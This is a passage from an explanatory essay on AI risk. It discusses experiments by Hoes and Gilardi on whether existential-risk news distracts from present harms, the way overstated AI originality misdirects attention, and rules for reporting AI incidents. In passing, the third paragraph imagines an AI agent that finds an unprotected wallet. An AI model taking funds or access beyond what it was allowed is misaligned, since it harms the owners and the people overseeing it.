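One result did hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false. After a correction for this, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.051$). In the third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, so the earlier result may well have been chance.

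The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of danger at once. Someone can read five headlines about extinction and still care about wrongful arrests. But the experiments don't show whether governments and charities neglect one danger when they work on the other. If a regulator has 20 staff, for example, those it assigns to one problem have less time for the other. Finding out would require following budgets, staff and laws over several years.

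Overstating AI's originality can also misdirect people's attention. About one in ten Americans in the Pew survey first thought of robots or science fiction when asked what technology AI brought to mind. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous by inventing a new weapon may overlook an agent that finds an unprotected wallet. Companies that exaggerate their models' discoveries can encourage this mistake, and so can campaigners who want people to take AI seriously.

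The rules for reporting incidents are a more practical focus. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover the kind of incidents OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI was developing a voluntary reporting scheme, but Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the existing laws instead.
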